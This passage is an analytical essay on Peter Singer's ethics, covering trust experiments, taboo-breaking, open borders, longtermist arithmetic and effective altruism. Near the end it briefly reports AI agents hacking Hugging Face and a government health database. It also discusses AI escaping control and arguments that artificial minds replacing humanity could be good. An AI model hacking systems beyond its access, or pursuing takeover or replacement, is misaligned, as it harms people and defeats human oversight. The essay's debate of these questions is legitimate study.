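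Both reactions occur. A German humanist foundation honoured Singer for his work on behalf of great apes, and in Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *On the Debate Surrounding Peter Singer* its representative admits to having distrusted him because of the debate in the 1990s, until reading his books. Johnson had the opposite reaction. Singer gave her a collection of his writings, inscribed with the hope that it would help her answer questions about animals, and she left it to a friend in her will. A letter to The New York Review of Books in reply to Singer's account of the protests condemned them, but expressed concern that readers would take his theories for the whole of applied ethics. Sales figures include people who bought the book out of curiosity, but they don't show how many decided not to read it.

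Psychologists have tested part of the worry. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a dilemma in which you can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. In one experiment, 144 Americans learned how a partner had answered, then played a trust game with that partner for real money. Each player could give the partner any share of a small sum, the experimenters multiplied the amount given, and the partner decided how much to return. Players gave 59% of their money to partners who refused to push the stranger and 40% to partners who would push him.

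Players did not distrust every consequentialist judgment. The gap disappeared when the trolley could be diverted onto a track where it would kill one worker instead of five. It reversed in a mercy-killing case in which a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Players gave 64% to partners who would kill him and 51% to partners who would not. That case is closer to euthanasia than the footbridge case is, although a newborn cannot make such a request.

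Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, think much of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that people trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants each met eight partners who had answered versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, and they mostly trusted partners who shared their view. Since most participants favoured minimising harm, they trusted the partners who favoured it more. Either explanation implies that Singer's views on infant euthanasia, which most people reject, would make people trust him less. But these participants were deciding how much money to risk on a stranger about whom they knew only one thing. A reader of *Practical Ethics* can assess a whole book of arguments, and may be persuaded by the one about pigs even if they don't trust Singer.

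There is better evidence that reading such arguments can change what people do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other did the same with "The Singer Solution to World Poverty". Each group could also watch a video on its topic. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

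Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted no difference in purchases, while Singer and Bradford Cokelet had predicted a substantial one, so the result was not simply what everyone involved had hoped for. It is unclear what caused the change, because all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians and the optional video included footage from factory farms. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer with 730 students, reported a similar effect. Someone who bought *Practical Ethics* because of the protests could plausibly have changed what they ate after reading its chapter on animals. But the students read what their teachers assigned, so the experiment does not show how many people a scandal attracts or puts off.

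### Choosing which unpopular views to defend

Singer considers consequences when he chooses what to work on. As a graduate student at Oxford around 1970, he could have focused on the Vietnam War, which was the background to his thesis on civil disobedience, or on global poverty. He chose animals partly because the subject was neglected. Campaigners, who were not philosophers, handed out leaflets with pictures of puppies and kittens. A researcher could reply that 90% of laboratory animals were rats, mice and similar animals, and many people would lose interest. Singer thought he could supply the missing argument that the suffering of these animals mattered too.

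Singer thinks someone should voice an unpopular view if good arguments or evidence support it and it is at least as plausible as the alternatives. He agrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that one person sometimes has to break a taboo before others admit that they agree. Once Singer had tenure, he felt he could do this more safely than junior academics could.

Wiblin objected that the public may be bad at telling good arguments from bad ones, so strong taboos might be useful for keeping dangerous ideas out. Singer replied that somebody will break the taboos anyway and benefit from attacking the people who enforce them, as he thought Donald Trump had done. He added that strict enforcement would lead away from liberal democracy. His first point is the weaker one, because he also said that racists and antisemites had become more open since Trump's rise, which suggests that the old taboos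 had been restraining them.

In his 2021 essay, Singer argues that free speech should cover evidence and arguments, even offensive ones, but not speech that incites hatred. He would let people deny the Holocaust, in which three of his grandparents died, because he thinks the overwhelming evidence persuades better than a prison sentence. He now co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which gives controversial arguments an academic outlet.

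Singer does not think every defensible view is worth the trouble of defending, though. He once reviewed a book about sex with animals and concluded that the criminal law should not get involved when neither the animal nor anyone else is harmed. Critics were still attacking him for it years later. A psychotherapist told him the review had helped some distressed patients, but in 2019 he thought it would probably have been wiser to turn down the invitation to write it. In 2024 he nevertheless defended his journal's decision to publish an article on the same subject, because people go to prison for acts that may have harmed nobody.

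When Marchese asked whether his controversial views had damaged his larger project, Singer conceded that they might have. But he said that people ask him these questions, and that if he gave vague answers he would lose his reputation as a rigorous philosopher, which is one reason they listen to him. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* provides some support for this, since its participants associated utilitarian answers with competence and the opposite answers with warmth. Singer's argument is a good reason to answer frankly when asked, but it is a weaker reason to raise a subject himself and not a reason to accept an invitation to review a book.

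### The exception for open borders

Singer's attitude to immigration seems very different. Listeners had asked Wiblin whether letting people move freely from poor countries to rich ones might be among the best ways to help global development. Singer accepted that this might be true in theory but thought campaigners should not pursue it. He said that even small increases in immigration had helped elect Trump, take Britain out of the European Union and keep a pro-coal government in power in Poland. Such governments are bad for would-be immigrants and catastrophic for efforts to limit climate change. He called it "extremely naive" to advocate open borders without considering these effects.

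Wiblin agreed that fear of migration was probably the best single predictor of support for Trump and Brexit, but said it had surprisingly little to do with the actual rate of legal migration. He suggested that pictures of disorder during the Syrian refugee crisis had mattered more. Singer accepted that people feared losing control of their borders rather than the number of migrants, as Australians had when asylum seekers arrived in small boats from Indonesia. He said open borders would mean having no control at all.

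This reply narrows his argument considerably. If voters mind disorder more than numbers, a government might admit many more people through an orderly visa system without the same backlash, and reformers could campaign for that. His examples also concern migrants who arrived, or whom voters expected to arrive, rather than philosophers or charities who argued for open borders. Even firm proof that refugee arrivals increase the far-right vote would not show that arguing for open borders does so. Politicians might use such arguments to frighten people, but Singer gave no case in which they had.

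Singer can say that he applies one standard to euthanasia and open borders, since in each case he asks what will happen if he speaks. He also gave a clear answer about borders and explained why he would not campaign. Not campaigning did not make him less rigorous as a philosopher. But he asks for different amounts of evidence in the two cases. He was confident that advocating open borders would do serious political harm, although he could not show how much advocacy contributes. When Wiblin suggested that the euthanasia controversy might have turned people against his other causes, Singer said he had no way of knowing, but still thought the controversy had probably helped.

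## Effective altruism, future generations and extinction risk

In 2019 Singer accepted the argument for longtermism, but he doubted that anyone knew how to reduce some of the risks that longtermists worry about. He also feared that few people would join the effective altruism movement if it were best known for trying to prevent extinction.

### Whether unlived lives count

If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, more than 8 billion people would die, which would be terrible on any view. The total view also counts the loss of everyone who might have lived later, which a person-affecting view does not.

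A simple example shows why Singer once wanted an alternative to the total view. Suppose a couple could have a happy child but would rather not. On the total view, the child's happiness is a reason to have her, but most people do not think the couple owe anything to a child who will never exist. Singer's 1970s paper defended a view closer to that opinion.

Singer did not explain Parfit's reply in the interview, but Parfit's best-known objection to person-affecting views concerns choices that affect who will exist. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that would give any child she conceives now a painful condition for life. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. The first child's life would be worth living despite the pain, so being conceived would not be worse for that child. On a person-affecting view, the woman therefore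 has no reason to wait for the child's sake, yet almost everyone thinks she should wait.

The problem also applies to whole generations. A government that uses up its country's resources changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Two centuries later, everyone alive may exist only because of that policy, so it has made none of them worse off, however poor they are.

The total view can explain what is wrong in both cases, but it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units of well-being each, have a trillion units between them. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have twice as much, so their world is better on the total view. Ranking populations by average well-being avoids this, but it implies that adding people in slightly less agony to a world of torture victims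 would be an improvement. Parfit looked for a "Theory X" that would do better but never found a satisfactory one.

In 2019 Singer was somewhat inclined to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because he does not trust our intuitions about such strange choices. He was more cautious when Marchese raised it in 2024, saying it was not his clear view and he was still fairly open-minded.

### What a ten per cent chance is worth

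Singer thinks it would be a mistake to set the total view aside because of this uncertainty, since the loss would be so great if the view turned out to be true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) had already argued in *The Point of View of the Universe* that even people who reject the total view should admit they could be wrong, and should therefore give a possible future life some value, perhaps 10% of the value of a similar life today.

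Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how much difference this makes:

1. If there are 100 million births a year for a billion years, there will be 10^17 future lives.
2. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves, on average, 100 million of those lives.
3. Someone who thinks the total view has a 10% chance of being true should count this as 10 million lives.
4. If only the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 counted, the project would save about 8 lives.

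So even someone who is 90% sure that future lives do not count should think that those lives make up nearly all of the project's value. Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, similarly estimates that raising the chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point is equivalent to saving about a billion lives. He adds that the argument does not require utilitarianism, because any view that gives weight to impartially improving expected welfare leads to a very similar conclusion.

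But this reasoning works almost as well for views that hardly anyone should take seriously. If the chance that the total view is true were one in a million instead of 10%, the project would still be worth 100 lives, which is far more than 8. A person almost certain that the total view was false would still have to live by it, and anyone could override her decisions by inventing a theory with even larger stakes. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

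Singer could reply that 10% is not a tiny chance. He could add that we can refuse to act on theories almost nobody finds credible and still give weight to one he considers coherent when he has no better alternative. His doubts about population ethics would then be ordinary uncertainty about which serious theory is right. But this reply does not help with the one-in-a-billion change in risk, which is a tiny probability. The argument is more convincing for projects that might reduce the danger noticeably.

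The case for reducing extinction risk also assumes that future lives will be good. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that this was a reasonable assumption, though it is a bigger one for him than for most people, because he also counts the suffering of farm animals. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, though by less. If the happy future is sufficiently more likely, survival still has the higher expected value, but someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best could reasonably disagree.

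### Knowing what would help

Money spent on future lives is wasted unless it changes what happens, even if those lives matter enormously. Singer's usual example of a risk we understand is an asteroid. In a 2013 essay, Beckstead, Singer and Wage explained that NASA had tracked most of the large asteroids nearby and studied several ways to deflect one, including a nuclear strike. In 2019 Singer thought we also had a good idea of how to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and perhaps of pandemics. He was much less confident that anything people did now would stop a superintelligent AI from taking over.

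Wiblin replied that some people, such as researchers at the forefront of machine learning, could surely do better than a 50-50 guess. This is a strong reply because even a slight edge over even odds can save many lives in expectation. Suppose a research project will change the risk of extinction by one in a billion, with a 51% chance of lowering it and a 49% chance of raising it. Using the earlier figures, the project has an expected gain of 5.1 million lives and an expected loss of 4.9 million. The net expected gain is 200,000 lives, compared with zero at even odds.

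So Wiblin does not need to be confident that the research will work, but he does need a reason to think it is more likely to help than to harm. If the odds of helping rather than harming were 49 to 51, the same project would lead to an expected loss of 200,000 lives. It can be hard to establish which is more likely for AI, since safety researchers might, for instance, help a company release a dangerous system sooner. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

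Two years after the interview, Singer suggested a way around the problem. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) discussed a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, that we may live just before life spreads through the galaxy. Singer granted that this could be true but warned that such high stakes can make present problems seem trivial and almost any means seem justified, as Marx's vision of communism did for Lenin and Stalin. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now. He wrote that escaping poverty and getting an education were about as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else.

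One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research, and said that Singer needed to explain why he believed it. The earlier figures support this objection, because they imply that a charity that saves a thousand children does twice as much good if it also lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the effect on extinction risk, and Singer gave no evidence about that. Another reader observed that people could have given the same warning about *Animal Liberation*, since someone might use the suffering of billions of animals to justify violence.

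By 2024 Singer was putting more weight on his doubts. He told Marchese that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, and that he would choose to prevent it in a thousand years if he could be certain of preventing more that way, but we do not have that certainty. He called it an open question whether it is as bad for a happy life never to begin as for an existing person to lose one, and said it could be reasonable to focus on the present. In 2019, by contrast, he thought that an open question about future lives was a reason to give them significant weight. Only his doubt about what works can justify focusing on the present, and that doubt applies much more to AI than to asteroids.

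That doubt has weakened with time. In 2019 Singer said that some AI researchers thought artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, and that if so, we would know more in 20 or 30 years about how to make it safe. Wiblin answered that forecasts ranged from 10 to 100 years, and that he wanted at least some people to work on the problem as insurance. Singer agreed that this was perfectly reasonable, but called it a modest investment.

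The insurance now looks like a good idea. On the podcast that Singer hosts with de Lazari-Radek, MacAskill said AI would more likely than not bring enormous changes, possibly within five or ten years. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) says the movement was right to warn a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what we want. He cites recent cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health database.

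A danger this close can matter a great deal even to someone who rejects longtermism. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A project that cut the risk of AI killing everyone alive by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average, not counting future generations.

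### The public face of the movement

Singer worried that a focus on AI would limit who joined effective altruism, a concern that would remain even if everyone knew how to make AI safe. In *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?*, published by Oxford Political Review in August 2019, he said that too many resources were going into speculative longtermism and that a continued focus on AI takeover would make effective altruism "a very narrow movement". He told Wiblin and Koehler that most charitable giving does not come from billionaires, and that the movement could transform philanthropy if it reached ordinary donors. He thought global poverty was the best way to attract them.

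Wiblin suggested that the two groups could use separate names. People focused on the distant future could call themselves longtermists and have the small, specialised movement that suited them. Singer thought this might help the other groups make their views clear, but he thought longtermists would benefit from belonging to a broad movement. He had seen people join the animal movement out of concern for cats and dogs, then learn that far more farm animals suffer, usually more severely, and begin working for them instead. Similarly, someone might join effective altruism to help the poor, hear the arguments for longtermism and become a researcher.

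This happened with MacAskill, who began by giving to the poor and now worries most about AI concentrating power in a few hands. But the comparison is imperfect, because a dog lover who starts campaigning for pigs extends the same concern to more animals, while a donor to poverty charities may have to accept a disputed view about people who do not yet exist. If the donor accepts it, poverty charities may lose her support, which is bad by Singer's own standards.

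It is also unclear whether extinction interests as few people as he thought. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. That counts against the idea that only a small group cares, but telling a researcher that society should spend more is much easier than giving away a tenth of your income. To test Singer's claim directly, researchers would have to show similar groups appeals about either poverty or extinction, then count how many in each gave money or joined effective altruism.

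In 2026 the movement became much better known, partly because the Trump administration attacked it. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that in September an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Singer replied in October that work on AI safety had provoked the administration, and linked to a *Fortune* article about its complaint that effective altruists promote "AI doom". This seems to support his fear about the public face of the movement. But Singer also quoted a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", so concern for animals, one of his own causes, can put people off too.

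The attacks also did not show that the public agreed with them. According to Singer, *The Economist* called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea" and reported that most people familiar with its principles support it. That finding excludes people who have not heard of the movement, and people can approve of a movement without joining it. Singer also mentioned a poll in which more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing. Some of them may be worried about their jobs rather than extinction, but clearly it is no longer only a few specialists who care about AI safety.

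Singer now defends AI safety as one of the movement's causes, while saying that he is not an "AI doomer" and that AI can go well. But he still introduces the movement through poverty. In his post, he mentions $1.4 billion in donations to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives and retells the story of the drowning child before he turns to AI. He does not use the argument about billions of years of future lives.

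### If happy machines replaced us

In the October post, Singer describes the aim of alignment research as making AI do what humanity wants. Singer (2015) set a different standard in *The Most Good You Can Do*, where he wrote that what matters is whether AI is friendly to the well-being of all sentient beings, including itself. An AI that did exactly what most people want might keep running factory farms. He also wrote that, considered impartially, replacing humans with another form of conscious intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe.

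Hedonism leads naturally to this view, because pleasure is equally good in any mind that can feel it. Combined with the total view, hedonism implies that a world of sufficiently happy machines would be better than ours even if the machines had killed us. On a person-affecting view, the machines' happiness could not make up for the deaths of everyone alive.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. *The standard case for delaying AI* concludes, more modestly, that the 10^17 future lives are a reason to prevent an AI takeover only if what came afterwards would be worse than a human future. An asteroid that destroyed civilisation would end its future, but an AI that wiped out humanity might go on to build a civilisation of its own.

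The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks such ideas are dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Singer's method for dealing with moral uncertainty lends this warning some support. If artificial minds would have ten times the well-being of all future humans, that gain would far outweigh 8 billion deaths, even with only 10% credence in the total view.

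But nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, so replacing us with them would be a gamble with the whole human future. Even with a possible tenfold gain, the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance that they were conscious was above one in ten and they would also be happy. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of Hendrycks's article, readers say that AIs might suffer, and that an AI that escaped human control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's well-being. One reader also asks why happy machines could not exist alongside humanity.

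These are good reasons for a utilitarian to oppose replacement now. They would no longer hold if we learned that the machines were conscious, that they would live far better than we do, and that there was no room for both. In The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* (2025), Singer discussed which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. His clearest answer is still the one he gave Walker in 2023, when he said that we should wish such beings luck.
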